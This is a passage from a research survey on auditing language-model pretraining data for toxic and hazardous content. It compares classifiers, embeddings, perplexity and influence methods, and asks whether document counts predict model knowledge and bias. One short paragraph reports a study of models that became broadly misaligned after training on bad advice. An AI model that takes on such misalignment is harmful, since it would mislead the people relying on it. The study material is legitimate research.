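With f at 0.5 percent, a harmless page of one chunk has a 0.5 percent chance of being flagged. The chance rises to about 5 percent for a page of 10 chunks (5,000 characters) and 18 percent for a page of 40. Errors on the same page tend to be correlated, so the real increase is probably slower, but a corpus of long documents will still have a larger share of its pages flagged than a corpus of short ones with the same kind of text.

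Averaging the scores has the opposite problem, because one abusive chunk among 40 harmless ones barely changes the average. An auditor can avoid both problems by reporting the share of chunks and the share of pages that the classifier flags.

### Whose text classifiers flag

Toxicity classifiers make more mistakes on some people's writing than on others'. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) examined bias against African American English. Gehman and colleagues cite it as evidence that classifiers overestimate toxicity in that dialect, and warn that filtering a corpus with Perspective could remove text by African American authors. As with C4's obscenity list, this bias would also distort comparisons between corpora.

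Perspective has similar problems with identity and language. Hartmann and colleagues report that an early version gave high scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". In another case, it scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97. It also rates German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. Ranking corpora in different languages by Perspective score could therefore give badly wrong results. Researchers can measure these gaps but can't trace their causes, because Jigsaw has not documented who labeled the training comments.

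In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) examined which people filtering removes from a corpus. They took five samples of about 103,000 English documents from Common Crawl, identified some 128,000 mentions of well-known people in each, and applied seven filters. C4's obscenity list removed 4.2 percent of the mentions of Western women and 2.3 percent of those of Western men. A classifier from the developers of Dolma, an open corpus, removed 0.9 percent for women and 0.3 percent for men. Some of this gap reflects real pornography, since pornographic actor was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the filters removed.

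The classifiers also flagged different sentences as harmful. On the same text, Perspective flagged 459 sentences, a program called profanity-check flagged 2,155, and the Dolma classifier flagged 2,649. Profanity-check flagged 90 percent of the sentences Perspective flagged but only 36 percent of those the Dolma classifier flagged. Stranisci and Hardmeier used a high threshold of 0.8 for Perspective and profanity-check, which may explain part of the difference in totals.

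Two of the seven filters screened text for quality rather than harm. One favored text resembling Wikipedia and removed 15 percent of sentences, but it kept more than 90 percent of those the other filters had flagged as harmful. The other favored text resembling pages that Reddit users had shared and upvoted. It removed 45 percent of sentences and kept 69 percent of the flagged ones. Both filters therefore increased the share of flagged sentences in the remaining text, the second by about a quarter.

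*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) compared filters with human judgment. The study ran four pretraining filters and three guardrails (models that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs) on Common Crawl sentences that mention gender or regional origin. C4's obscenity list and all three guardrails flagged sentences about transgender people 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as sentences about cisgender people. The guardrails agreed only moderately with one another. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance much as alpha does, was 0.60 for one pair and between 0.30 and 0.34 for the other two.

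Two linguistics students then read 500 of the sentences. They would have kept 88.5 percent of those that a filter had flagged and 91.3 percent of those that a guardrail had flagged. This suggests very low precision, but the figures don't describe a typical corpus because Stranisci and colleagues had chosen extra sentences on which the systems disagreed. They also asked the students whether to remove each sentence, considering the harm of both removing and keeping it, so a student could find a sentence toxic and still want to keep it. The kappa between the two students was only 0.46.

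The guardrails also flagged between 1.5 and 4.2 percent of the sentences that no filter had flagged. More than two thirds of the flags from Llama Guard, Meta's guardrail, concerned intellectual property or privacy, so an audit with Llama Guard would partly measure text that Meta's policy covers but few people would call toxic.

### Changes in Perspective over time

Jigsaw has retrained Perspective several times, often without telling users. Pozzobon and colleagues measured the effect by rescoring the 100,000 sentence openings that Gehman and colleagues had published as prompts for language models. Perspective rated 21,744 of them toxic in 2020 and 11,676 in February 2023. About 10,000 had changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 had changed the other way.

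The 2020 percentages for GPT-2's training text would therefore probably be lower with the later version. It is unclear how much lower, because Gehman and colleagues selected the prompts to cover the range of scores evenly, so toxic text is far more common among the prompts than in the corpus.

Retraining a classifier can also change comparisons. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored existing output from 37 language models in a public benchmark that was about six months old. The measured share of toxic output changed for 13 models, and one OpenAI model rose from 35th place to 23rd. Corpora scored a year apart could switch places in the same way.

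Researchers will not be able to score new corpora or rescore old ones with Perspective after December 31, 2026, which Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives as the last day of service. The announcement offers no help with moving to another tool, and Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access after February 2026. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, which researchers can use to compare new classifiers with Perspective.

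For new work, they recommend classifiers with downloadable weights and clear version numbers. Using a fixed version prevents silent changes, but the scores may still be invalid. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's data and, according to its documentation, scores profanity as toxic regardless of the writer's intent.

### What the rate of harmful completions measures

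In the test described at the start, six base models continued 10,376 snippets of web pages. The models were three sizes of Google's Gemma 2, two of Meta's Llama 3.2, and Mistral 7B. Mendu and colleagues report that 26.7 percent of the completions were harmful, and they argue that harmful text in corpora carries over into what models write.

The overall rate of 26.7 percent depends heavily on the choice of snippets. Mendu and colleagues took them from pages with harmful or related content and cut each one where a toxic continuation seemed most likely. The result was toxic 76 percent of the time when the opening was already toxic, and 12 percent of the time when it was safe or topical. These rates imply that about 23 percent of the openings were toxic. If half had been, the overall rate for the same models would have been about 44 percent. Comparing 26.7 percent with the 4.1 percent of Common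 Crawl pages that are toxic therefore doesn't show that models amplify toxicity.

The 76 percent figure is also hard to interpret because the prompted classifier labeled the opening and the continuation together, so a toxic opening could make the combined text count as toxic even if the model's continuation was harmless. The 12 percent figure is more informative because the toxicity in those cases had to come from the continuation or from its combination with the opening.

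These results show that base models often continue harmful text with more harmful text, and sometimes do the same with harmless text. They don't show how much the amount of toxic text in a corpus affects this behavior, because Mendu and colleagues didn't train any models on different data. The six models gave similar results, but we can't tell whether that is evidence for or against an effect of the corpus without knowing how much toxic text each model was trained on.

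Mendu and colleagues also used the same prompt to score both the corpora and the completions, so the same mistakes, such as those on news reports, can appear in both sets of scores. Hartmann and colleagues describe the same problem with Perspective. Their review includes 29 papers in which researchers used it to filter pretraining data and 61 in which they used it to evaluate language models. When researchers use one tool both to filter a model's pretraining data and to evaluate that model, the evaluation can't reveal the filter's mistakes.

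Mendu and colleagues plan to run a more direct test by training models on filtered and unfiltered versions of a corpus and comparing how the models behave.

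## Estimates from embeddings and other similarity measures

An auditor who has collected a few hundred hazardous pages can search a corpus for similar pages. The usual tool is an embedding, a list of numbers that a trained model computes from a text. Texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings, even if they share few words.

Auditors usually compare two embeddings, which are lists of hundreds or thousands of numbers, by their cosine similarity. They multiply the numbers in the same positions, add up the products, and divide the total by the product of the two embeddings' lengths. An embedding's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have a length of 5, so their cosine similarity is (12 + 12) ÷ 25, or 0.96. For (3, 4) and (4, −3), it is 0.

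Auditors commonly estimate hazardous content from embeddings in three ways. They can count the pages whose similarity to a known hazardous example is above a cutoff. They can also use software to group pages with similar embeddings into clusters, then read a few pages from each cluster and label the whole cluster. The third method is to train a small classifier on embeddings, which takes little compute because the embedding model has already extracted features from the text. *Safety Pretraining* describes a classifier of this kind that sorts text into six safety categories. Its training data included 3,000 posts from the forum 4chan, 3,000 toxic examples from a research dataset, and 30,000 mostly safe pages from FineWeb. With this data, the classifier could partly learn to recognize forum posts instead of harm.

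### How the cutoff changes the estimate

Suppose a corpus of 1 million pages contains 2,000 hazardous ones, a prevalence of 0.2 percent. An auditor measures how similar each page is to the nearest of 300 known hazardous pages. The last column shows the share of the corpus that the auditor would flag by setting the cutoff at the bottom of each similarity band.

| Similarity to nearest example | Pages | Hazardous pages | Flagged share |
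|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 or more | 500 | 400 | 0.05% |
| 0.80 to 0.85 | 1,500 | 800 | 0.2% |
| 0.75 to 0.80 | 6,000 | 500 | 0.8% |
| 0.70 to 0.75 | 22,000 | 200 | 3.0% |
| Below 0.70 | 970,000 | 100 | – |

Lowering the similarity cutoff from 0.85 to 0.70 raises the estimate sixtyfold. A cutoff of 0.80 gives the right total, but only because the 800 harmless pages it includes happen to offset the 800 hazardous pages it misses. The auditor can avoid choosing a cutoff by labeling a random sample from every similarity band, multiplying each band's hazardous fraction by its size, and adding the results, though the huge bottom band is still the hardest to estimate.

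Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, ran a search of this kind for leaked test questions. They computed embeddings for 1 percent of the pretraining data of Olmo 3, a model with public training data, and for all of its post-training data. Processing this text, about 260 gigabytes, took two days on eight high-end processors. For two sets of programming problems, they then had a language model judge whether the closest matches contained essentially the same problem. Almost none did at the low end of the similarity range they sampled. Above a similarity of 0.8, 60 to 85 percent did, so a sizable minority of even these very close matches were false.

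A similarity cutoff that works for one subject may be useless for another. For a benchmark of multistep reasoning, the highest similarity to anything in the data was only about 0.4, and Spiesberger and colleagues found no duplicates when they read the top matches. Embedding models also differ in how far apart they place texts, so an auditor who changes models has to choose the cutoff again.

### What embeddings find that word searches miss

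The same search is good evidence that embeddings can find paraphrases. Developers try to remove leaked test questions by looking for shared strings of text, such as 13 words in a row. Spiesberger and colleagues applied several of these published methods to the duplicates they had found, and none removed more than 6.5 percent. One pair consists of two programs that flatten a nested list but share almost no wording. The comparison favors embeddings somewhat because an embedding search selected the pairs, and it doesn't measure how many duplicates that search missed.

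Embeddings should help find hazardous pages that a keyword list misses, because a page that never names its materials may still have an embedding close to that of a page that does. An embedding model trained on many languages can also place a German page near an English one on the same subject. An auditor could then search both languages with one set of examples, instead of relying on keyword lists, which are often much shorter outside English. The embeddings are probably less accurate in languages with little training text, so the auditor would still need to check results in each language.

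### Maps of web corpora

Several groups have classified web corpora by topic. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, sorted a cleaned corpus of 200 billion tokens into 24 topics and 24 formats, such as news article or tutorial. They had a large language model label a sample of pages, then trained a small embedding model to imitate its labels. Adult content made up 1.1 percent of the corpus, crime and law 3.1 percent, science and technology 4.1 percent, and health 6.5 percent.

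Such a map can reveal side effects of filtering. When Wettig and colleagues filtered pages for educational value, adult content fell to almost nothing, but science and technology rose to 15.8 percent and health to 14.3 percent. A filter that removes pornography may therefore increase the share of text most likely to contain hazardous knowledge.

The largest map is *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), which covers 23.6 billion documents and 24 trillion tokens. A small language model labeled every document on 12 attributes, including subject, document type and the education a reader would need. The labeling took about 90,000 GPU-hours. An auditor could use these labels to quickly pull out all the microbiology pages written for graduate students, which would be a good place to look for hazardous biology. But the labels describe subject and level, not hazard, so the number of those pages isn't an estimate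 of how much hazardous biology the corpus contains.

### Closeness in subject, not intent

Wettig and colleagues also tested whether clustering without labels would produce categories similar to their topics and formats. They used embeddings to divide the corpus into 24 clusters and made the comparison using normalized mutual information, which is 0 when two sets of categories are unrelated and 1 when each determines the other. It was 0.46 between clusters and topics but only 0.13 between clusters and formats, which they describe as covering a page's "style, intent and venue". Using 576 clusters changed these figures by no more than 0.03.

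This evidence is indirect, because a format such as "tutorial" is only loosely related to whether a writer means harm, but it suggests that embeddings mainly capture subject. Other researchers use them for that purpose. *TATA* (2023), a paper on detecting whether a writer is for or against something, treats two passages as on the same topic if their similarity is at least 0.70, and determines the writer's stance separately.

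Embeddings may place a suicide-prevention guide very close to a page that encourages suicide, and vaccine research very close to weapons research on the same virus. An auditor who counts the documents nearest to known weapons papers could end up counting mostly virology. Trained classifiers can also confuse subject with intent, as Mendu and colleagues found when theirs wrongly flagged news reports, but their training labels at least distinguish the two.

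Clustering can also miss hazardous text when it is rare. If 1 token in 100,000 were hazardous, Wettig and colleagues' corpus would contain 2 million hazardous tokens. Dividing the corpus into 576 equal clusters would put about 347 million tokens in each. Even if all the hazardous text landed in one cluster, it would make up only 0.6 percent of that cluster. An auditor who read 50 random pages from it would have about a 75 percent chance of seeing nothing hazardous and labeling the cluster harmless.

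### Audits of image and caption datasets

Developers have trained image generators on several datasets of captioned images that the nonprofit LAION built from Common Crawl. LAION selected the image-caption pairs with CLIP, a model that computes comparable embeddings for images and text, and kept those whose two embeddings were similar enough. The minimum similarity was 0.3 for LAION-400M, which has about 400 million pairs, and 0.28 for the later LAION-2B-en, which has over 2 billion.

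In *Into the LAION's Den*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) tested whether hateful captions were more common in LAION-2B-en than in the smaller LAION-400M. They ran a hate speech classifier on 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from LAION-2B-en. It flagged 0.298 percent of the first sample (95 percent interval 0.292 to 0.304) and 0.344 percent of the second (0.341 to 0.347). They report an increase of about 12 percent, which compares the top of the first interval with the bottom of the second. The estimates themselves differ by 15 percent. The estimated number of hateful captions in the full datasets grew much more, from about 1.2 million to about 8 million, because LAION-2B-en is much larger. They suggest that its lower CLIP cutoff may have let in worse text, or that LAION may have drawn on lower-quality parts of Common Crawl.

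The larger dataset had the higher share at every classifier threshold tested. But the intervals cover only sampling error. The gap between the datasets is 0.046 percentage points, and an equally small difference in false-positive rates could account for it. The classifier gave a hate score of 0.90 to a caption claiming that "Biden's Spending Will Go To Illegal Immigrants", which some coders would call ordinary political rhetoric.

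LAION also trained a light classifier on CLIP's image embeddings to identify explicit images. The classifier was 96.1 percent accurate on 3,000 hand-labeled images. Because it uses only the image, it misses hateful captions on inoffensive pictures. Birhane and colleagues found hateful captions on about 6.3 percent of the images the classifier flagged and 0.24 percent of the rest. These figures imply that removing the flagged images would leave about two thirds of the hateful captions, because the classifier flags so few images.

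LAION (2024) used the same classifier at two cutoffs to release two cleaned versions of LAION-5B, its largest dataset. For one, it combined a cutoff of 0.95 with a keyword filter and removed 1.12 percent of the pairs. For the other, it lowered the cutoff to 0.45 and removed 3.04 percent. Both shares are smaller than the classifier's 3.9 percent error rate on the hand-labeled images, so neither is a reliable estimate of how much explicit material the dataset contained.

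LAION had withdrawn the original version after the Stanford Internet Observatory audited it for child sexual abuse material. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, combined classifiers, nearest-neighbor searches and hash matching, which compares a digital fingerprint of each image with lists of known material. Hash matching makes few false identifications but is largely limited to images already on a list, while the other methods can suggest new candidates for outside organizations to verify. According to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*, the audit found 3,226 suspected instances, and outside organizations confirmed 1,008 of them, or about one in every 5.8 million entries. LAION later removed 2,236 links that matched the lists. It describes this number as an upper bound on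 links to material those organizations know about, but there is no such bound for material they have not found.

### Using predictability instead of distance

Likelihood methods are closely related to embedding searches. An auditor trains a language model on hazardous text and flags any page that this model predicts unusually well. The usual measure is perplexity, which is lower for more predictable text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model gave the words in the text a geometric mean probability of 1 in 10.

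Corpus builders often train a small language model on Wikipedia and discard pages with high perplexity. In *Perplexed by Quality*, Jansen, Tong and colleagues (2022) instead trained a model on 23,702 pages marked as adult in the web corpus OSCAR, then flagged pages with low perplexity. They also trained ordinary classifiers and compared the methods on a gigabyte of OSCAR.

| Method | F1 on its own test set | Share of OSCAR flagged |
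|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT classifier, trained on tweets | 91% | 78.7% |
| FastText classifier, trained on tweets | 89% | 74.8% |
| FastText classifier, trained on longer texts | 91% | 65.4% |
| Perplexity below 4.22 | 94% | 0.49% |
| Perplexity below 5.31 | 98% | 0.79% |
| Perplexity below 13.51 | 99% | 1.01% |

The classifiers' results are obviously wrong, even though they scored about 90 percent on their test sets. Jansen and colleagues call the perplexity results more realistic, but a method can flag a plausible share of pages and still flag the wrong ones. They applied the cutoff of 13.51 to two files of about 119,000 pages each. The method flagged all 28 of the pages OSCAR had marked as adult in a file that had supplied some of the training text, but only 4 of 31 in a file that had supplied none. It flagged about 1.0 percent of the pages in both files, so an auditor who looked only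 at that share could not tell that recall had fallen so far.

Jansen and colleagues suggest that their model had learned only the kinds of adult content in its training files. The best cutoff also depended on the training set. It was 2,906 with 2,634 training pages and 13.51 with the larger set.

A page can also have low perplexity just because it is repetitive, since any model can predict boilerplate. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tested one remedy, which is to flag a page only if the specialized model predicts it much better than an ordinary model does.

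Stranisci and Hardmeier compared word lists and classifiers on the same Common Crawl samples, but no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared keywords, classifiers and embeddings on a single pretraining corpus using expert labels of hazard.

### Finding the texts that changed a behavior

All the methods so far judge a text by its content. Influence methods instead estimate its effect on a trained model. The most common kind, influence functions, asks how the model's behavior would change if one training text had counted slightly more:

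effect of text z on behavior f ∝ −∇f · H⁻¹∇L(z)

Here f could be the log-probability of a particular harmful answer, and ∇f is the direction of parameter change that would raise it fastest. L(z) is the model's prediction error on the text, so −∇L(z) is the direction in which training on the text moves the parameters. The score is high when the two directions align. H describes how sharply the error on the whole training set rises as the parameters move, and its inverse gives less weight to changes that would raise that error sharply. For a large model, H is too big to compute exactly, so researchers approximate it.

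These influence scores can identify text that affects a model's behavior. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) examined models that became broadly misaligned after training on examples of bad advice. Training on the high-scoring examples produced more misalignment than training on the low-scoring ones. The scores correlated somewhat with how wrong and how assertive the advice was, but selecting examples by those qualities worked less well than selecting them by influence. A human coder looking for the worst advice would therefore have missed some of the most influential examples. The most influential examples also differed between models, so influence is probably not a fixed property of a text.

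Influence methods also have validity problems. *Concept Influence* (2026) reports that standard influence functions gave high scores to text with relevant syntax, while a version based on concepts inside the model found text closer in meaning to the behavior. Simpler vector comparisons were often good enough when the training data closely resembled the test. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of removing or reweighting the data. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim.

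Much of this work concerns the small datasets used after pretraining, and scoring trillions of pretraining tokens would take far more compute. Computing influence scores also requires a trained model, so these methods are better suited to explaining a model's behavior than to forecasting it from the corpus.

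## Do counts predict what existing models know and do?

Researchers have repeatedly found that a model recalls a fact more reliably when many documents in its corpus mention it. They have much less evidence that counts predict behavior, and most of it concerns gender and racial bias in image models. Nearly all the evidence comes from comparing finished models with their training data. Such comparisons can show that counts and outcomes are correlated, but rarely that one causes the other.

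### Trivia questions and the documents behind them

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, compared models' answers to trivia questions with the number of relevant documents in the models' pretraining corpora. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", a document is relevant if it mentions both Dante and Florence. To count these documents, they searched 2.1 terabytes of text with software that recognizes people, places and things under their various names. They then grouped the questions by number of relevant documents and calculated each model's accuracy in each group.

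BLOOM, an open multilingual model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25 percent of the questions with 10 relevant documents and more than 55 percent of those with 10,000. The relation is roughly log-linear, so accuracy rises by a similar amount each time the number of relevant documents grows tenfold. Accuracy also depends on model size. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, this BLOOM model was over four times as accurate as a version with 560 million parameters.

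The counts are inexact. Kandpal and colleagues read 300 of the documents counted as relevant and found that 33 percent contained enough information to answer the question, while another 27 percent contained something useful. The error matters little if it is similar for every question, because multiplying all the counts by the same factor doesn't change the slope of a log-linear relation. Looser counts, which included every document that mentioned a question's subject (Dante) or every document that mentioned its answer (Florence), still correlated with accuracy overall, but not for questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents.

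Models may do worse on questions about rare facts because those questions are harder. Kandpal and colleagues checked this with human answers to a second set of questions, and people did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. But these people had the background text in front of them, so their answers show that rare facts aren't harder to look up, though they could still be harder to memorize.

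A retraining experiment gives stronger evidence. Kandpal and colleagues trained one 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4 and another on C4 with every document relevant to a sample of questions removed, about 30 percent of the corpus. The second model did much worse on questions that had many relevant documents in the full corpus. Both models did badly on questions that had only a few. At least for trivia, models seem to know the answers because they were trained on the relevant documents.

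### Arithmetic and images

In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) found that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, was over 20 percentage points more accurate on multiplications starting with 24 than on those starting with 23, which is less common in its pretraining corpus, the Pile. Someone who can multiply should find 23 × 18 about as easy as 24 × 18, however often each number appears in print.

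The model saw two worked examples before each new problem. Its multiplication accuracy was 77.6 percentage points higher when the first number was among the most frequent tenth than when it was among the least frequent tenth. The gap was 16.8 points for addition, where the model was 88 percent correct overall, against 36 percent for multiplication. The model had seen even the rarer numbers often, since they appear millions of times in the Pile.

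Frequency probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because round numbers such as 10 and 50 are easy to multiply as well as common in text. The gap was also small for converting decades to years, which only requires adding a zero and which the model almost always got right after eight examples. Frequency may matter most when a model has partly learned a skill, and less once it has a rule that works for every number.

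Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) extended this work to images in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*. They listed 4,029 concepts, such as "goldfish" and "brushing teeth", from 27 tests, and counted the training examples in which both the image and its caption matched each concept. They compared these counts with the performance of 34 models (10 that match images with text and 24 that generate images) and again found a roughly log-linear relation, which held for every training dataset and type of task they tried.

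A common concept is also more likely to have training images that closely resemble the test images, which alone could produce the relation. Udandarao and colleagues therefore examined a model trained on a set of 200 million images minus the 50 million most similar to the test images. The model did much worse, but concept counts still predicted which concepts it recognized best. They found a similar trend with entirely synthetic images and captions.

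Udandarao and colleagues, like Kandpal and colleagues, plot averages for groups of items with similar counts. Averaging makes a trend easy to see but hides how much items with the same count differ. A smooth line through the averages does not mean that a count can predict success on an individual item.

### Recall in models with open corpora

The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data of its OLMo models and saves many checkpoints, which are copies of a model at different stages of training. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used the checkpoints to follow how an OLMo model with 7 billion parameters learned 1,197 facts in 12 languages. They counted the documents in its corpus that mention both parts of a fact, such as France and Paris. After about 1.7 trillion tokens of training, the correlation between the logarithm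 of this count and the probability of correct recall was 0.93.

They then tested whether counts could predict recall of individual facts. For each language, they chose the count threshold that best separated recalled facts from the rest. In English, the best rule predicted recall for facts with at least 108 documents, and it was right 82 percent of the time. The model recalled about 80 percent of the English facts, so predicting recall every time would have been almost as accurate. In the other languages, accuracy ranged from 60 percent for Spanish to 84 percent for Greek.

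The rule worked worst in Spanish, Catalan, French and Turkish, which share an alphabet with English. The model could apparently transfer some facts that are rare in these languages but common in English, especially facts involving names. An auditor who counts hazardous documents in one language may therefore underestimate what a model can produce in that language.

This study also provides weak evidence that a fact's share of the corpus matters, as well as its count. Accuracy in English reached about 80 percent after 209 billion tokens and barely rose after that, even though the model was then trained on about eight times as much text. If only the count mattered, we would expect some further improvement. The share may matter too, perhaps because other facts compete for the same parameters, but the remaining errors may have other causes, such as confusing questions.

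Frequency also affects how models store and compare facts. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* examined whether a simple linear calculation can turn a model's internal representation of a subject, such as France, into that of a related object, such as Paris. How well the calculation works depends partly on how often the two appear together in the pretraining data, so a model's internals provide some evidence about its corpus. This could eventually help auditors study models whose weights are public but whose data is not.

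*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) trained models on controlled data to compare things such as the areas of two countries. During one phase of training, the models relied on how frequent the names were. The study then looked for the same phases in OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, but the smaller ones did not reliably learn the task. A count might therefore predict a model's mistakes at one stage of training and its correct answers at another.

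Researchers have to use substitutes for counts when a corpus is closed. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, then scored each reference for whether it was real and relevant. They used the number of scholarly works on a topic as a rough stand-in for how often it appears in training data. For 16 models of known size, the best fit was

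quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

where P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of works on the topic, and σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ) keeps the result between 0 and 1. The fit explains about 60 percent of the variation in quality. Model size alone explains 42 percent, and topic frequency adds 18.

The curve is steep in the middle and flat at both ends. A small model fails to recall rare topics, and a large model recalls common topics so well that more text hardly helps. Smith and colleagues also found that larger models recalled less-cited papers. The median citation count of correctly recalled papers was 2,419 for Llama 3.1 8B and 806 for Llama 3.1 405B.

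### What removing 90 percent of mentions would predict

If a filter removes nine tenths of the documents that mention a fact, the log-linear relation predicts that the model loses much less than nine tenths of its knowledge of that fact.

The BLOOM results correspond roughly to

accuracy = 15 + 10 × log₁₀(relevant documents)

in percent, which gives 25 percent for 10 documents and 55 percent for 10,000. Removing 90 percent of 10,000 documents leaves 1,000, and predicted accuracy falls to 45 percent. The predicted drop is 10 points whether the filter starts with 10,000 documents or 100. Removing 99 percent costs 20 points.

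In the formula from Smith and colleagues, a tenfold cut in S reduces the number inside σ by 0.46. The effect on quality depends on how well the model initially knew the topic.

| Share of mentions removed | BLOOM accuracy, starting with 10,000 documents | Reference quality, starting at 0.90 | Starting at 0.50 | Starting at 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 90% | 45% | 0.85 | 0.39 | 0.07 |
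| 99% | 35% | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| 99.9% | 25% | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.03 |

By the same formula, a developer could offset a 90 percent cut by making the model about twice as large, since 0.46 ÷ 1.48 is 0.31 and 10^0.31 is about 2. After a filter with 90 percent recall, a model would then need to be little more than one step up in size to learn the same knowledge. Raising recall from 90 to 99 percent would have as much effect as raising it from 0 to 90.

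These predictions could be too low or too high. S counts scholarly works, and a topic with ten times as many works probably has less than ten times as many mentions. In that case, cutting mentions tenfold would do more damage than the table suggests. A real filter also tends to remove whole subjects, including the background that makes a fact easier to learn. But if the filter misses the clearest explanations, the remaining documents may be unusually informative. The relation also can't describe complete removal, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. Experiments that pretrain models on filtered data can measure the effect directly.

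The log-linear relation makes rough counts more useful. If an auditor overestimates the number of relevant documents threefold, the predicted accuracy is only about 5 points too high on the BLOOM line. A hundredfold overestimate, which is quite possible for rare content, makes the prediction 20 points too high.

### From trivia to hazardous knowledge

None of these studies counted documents about weapons. Their results probably extend to hazardous facts, since there is no obvious reason a model would learn a toxin's name differently from a poet's birthplace. However, an audit normally counts something other than such facts.

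Kandpal and colleagues counted documents per fact, while auditors count documents per category. Suppose two corpora each contain 10,000 documents about dangerous pathogens. Every document in the first repeats the same well-known fact, while the second covers 1,000 facts in 10 documents each. On the BLOOM line, a model trained on the first corpus would correctly answer a question about its one fact 55 percent of the time, and a model trained on the second would correctly answer 25 percent of questions about its 1,000 facts. The second model would therefore answer questions about far more facts, even though the category counts are identical.

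A count of documents that mention a pathogen resembles the looser counts that failed for rare facts. Auditors who want to forecast capability would do better to start with specific questions, such as those in WMDP, and count the documents that help answer each one. This takes more work than a keyword search, but an index makes it feasible for an open corpus.

Even a good forecast of what a model recalls would leave much of its dangerous capability unexplained. Making a weapon involves procedures, judgment and troubleshooting. Smith and colleagues tested only scholarly references, and they caution that procedural knowledge may scale differently. A model that reasons well may also work out a step that no document describes.

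### Gender bias in image models

For behavior, the best correlational evidence comes from LAION-400M, the dataset of captioned images described earlier. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used software to find people in the whole dataset and label their perceived gender and ethnicity. They obtained labels for almost 200 million detected people. They also compiled about 2,600 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner". For each word, they took the images that had the word in their captions and showed only men or only women, and calculated the share that showed women.

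They compared these shares with the associations models had learned. For CLIP models trained on the dataset, they measured whether each word's embedding was closer to images of women or of men. They had two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion produce pictures for each word. A straight line through the data explained 57 to 71 percent of the variation in one CLIP model's associations, depending on the test images, and about 64 percent in Stable Diffusion's.

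This is strong evidence that a model's gender associations follow those in its data. The two sets of labels could share errors, because a model that helped label the training images also labeled the generated ones. But a human check of the dataset labels found no confusion between men and women, so shared errors probably don't explain much of the relation.

The results for ethnicity were inconclusive. People labeled Middle Eastern appeared with captions containing crime-related words about three times as often as expected, and people labeled Black about one and a half times as often. But for most of the words, there were too few images of non-white people for Girrbach and colleagues to establish how far models pick up such associations. Hazardous text is also rare, so a researcher who tried to correlate it with behavior category by category could also have too few examples.

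The study also compares words within one dataset. It shows that a model associates women more strongly with "nurse" than with "sailor" if its data does, but it can't show that a dataset with more stereotypes overall would produce a more biased model. Comparing two corpora by their share of toxic pages requires evidence that differences between datasets predict differences between models.

### Bias that seemed to grow

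If models reproduce the associations in their data, they should not exaggerate them. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, investigated why Stable Diffusion appeared to do so. They chose 62 occupations and measured the share of women in training images whose captions named each one. They then generated 500 images from each of four simple prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". Amplification is the increase in distance from an even split:

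amplification = |generated share − 50| − |training share − 50|

For engineers, about 25 percent of the training images showed women, but only 10 percent of the generated ones did. The distance from an even gender split therefore grew from 25 to 40 percentage points, an amplification of 15 points. Amplification averaged 12.57 points over all occupations and prompts.

Much of this arose because people who write captions tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. For mechanics, 68 percent of captions for women stated gender, compared with only 30 percent of captions for men. Suppose the training images show 100 male and 20 female mechanics, so that 17 percent are women. If we set aside captions that state gender, about 70 men and 6 women remain, and the share of women falls to 8 percent. A model asked for "a mechanic" could reproduce this 8 percent exactly and still seem to exaggerate the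 bias in its data when compared with the 17 percent.

Seshadri and colleagues repeated the comparison with captions that were more like the prompts.

| Training captions used for the comparison | Average amplification, in points |
|---|---|
| All that name the occupation | 12.57 |
| Those that don't state gender | 8.66 |
| Those most similar to the prompts | 6.76 |
| Those most similar to the prompts that don't state gender | 4.35 |
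| Any, with the same captions also serving as prompts | 0.68 |

The last figure is artificially low because many of the captions specified which gender to draw. For captions that didn't, amplification was 2.05 points, still far below the original estimate. Between these comparisons, the researchers changed the texts they compared, while the model changed little or not at all.

Comparing completions of hand-picked openings, such as those in Mendu and colleagues' test, with the average page in a corpus creates the same mismatch. It is fairer to compare them with how similar passages in the corpus continue. For the same reason, the share of toxic pages in a whole corpus may predict very little about how a model responds to a particular kind of prompt.

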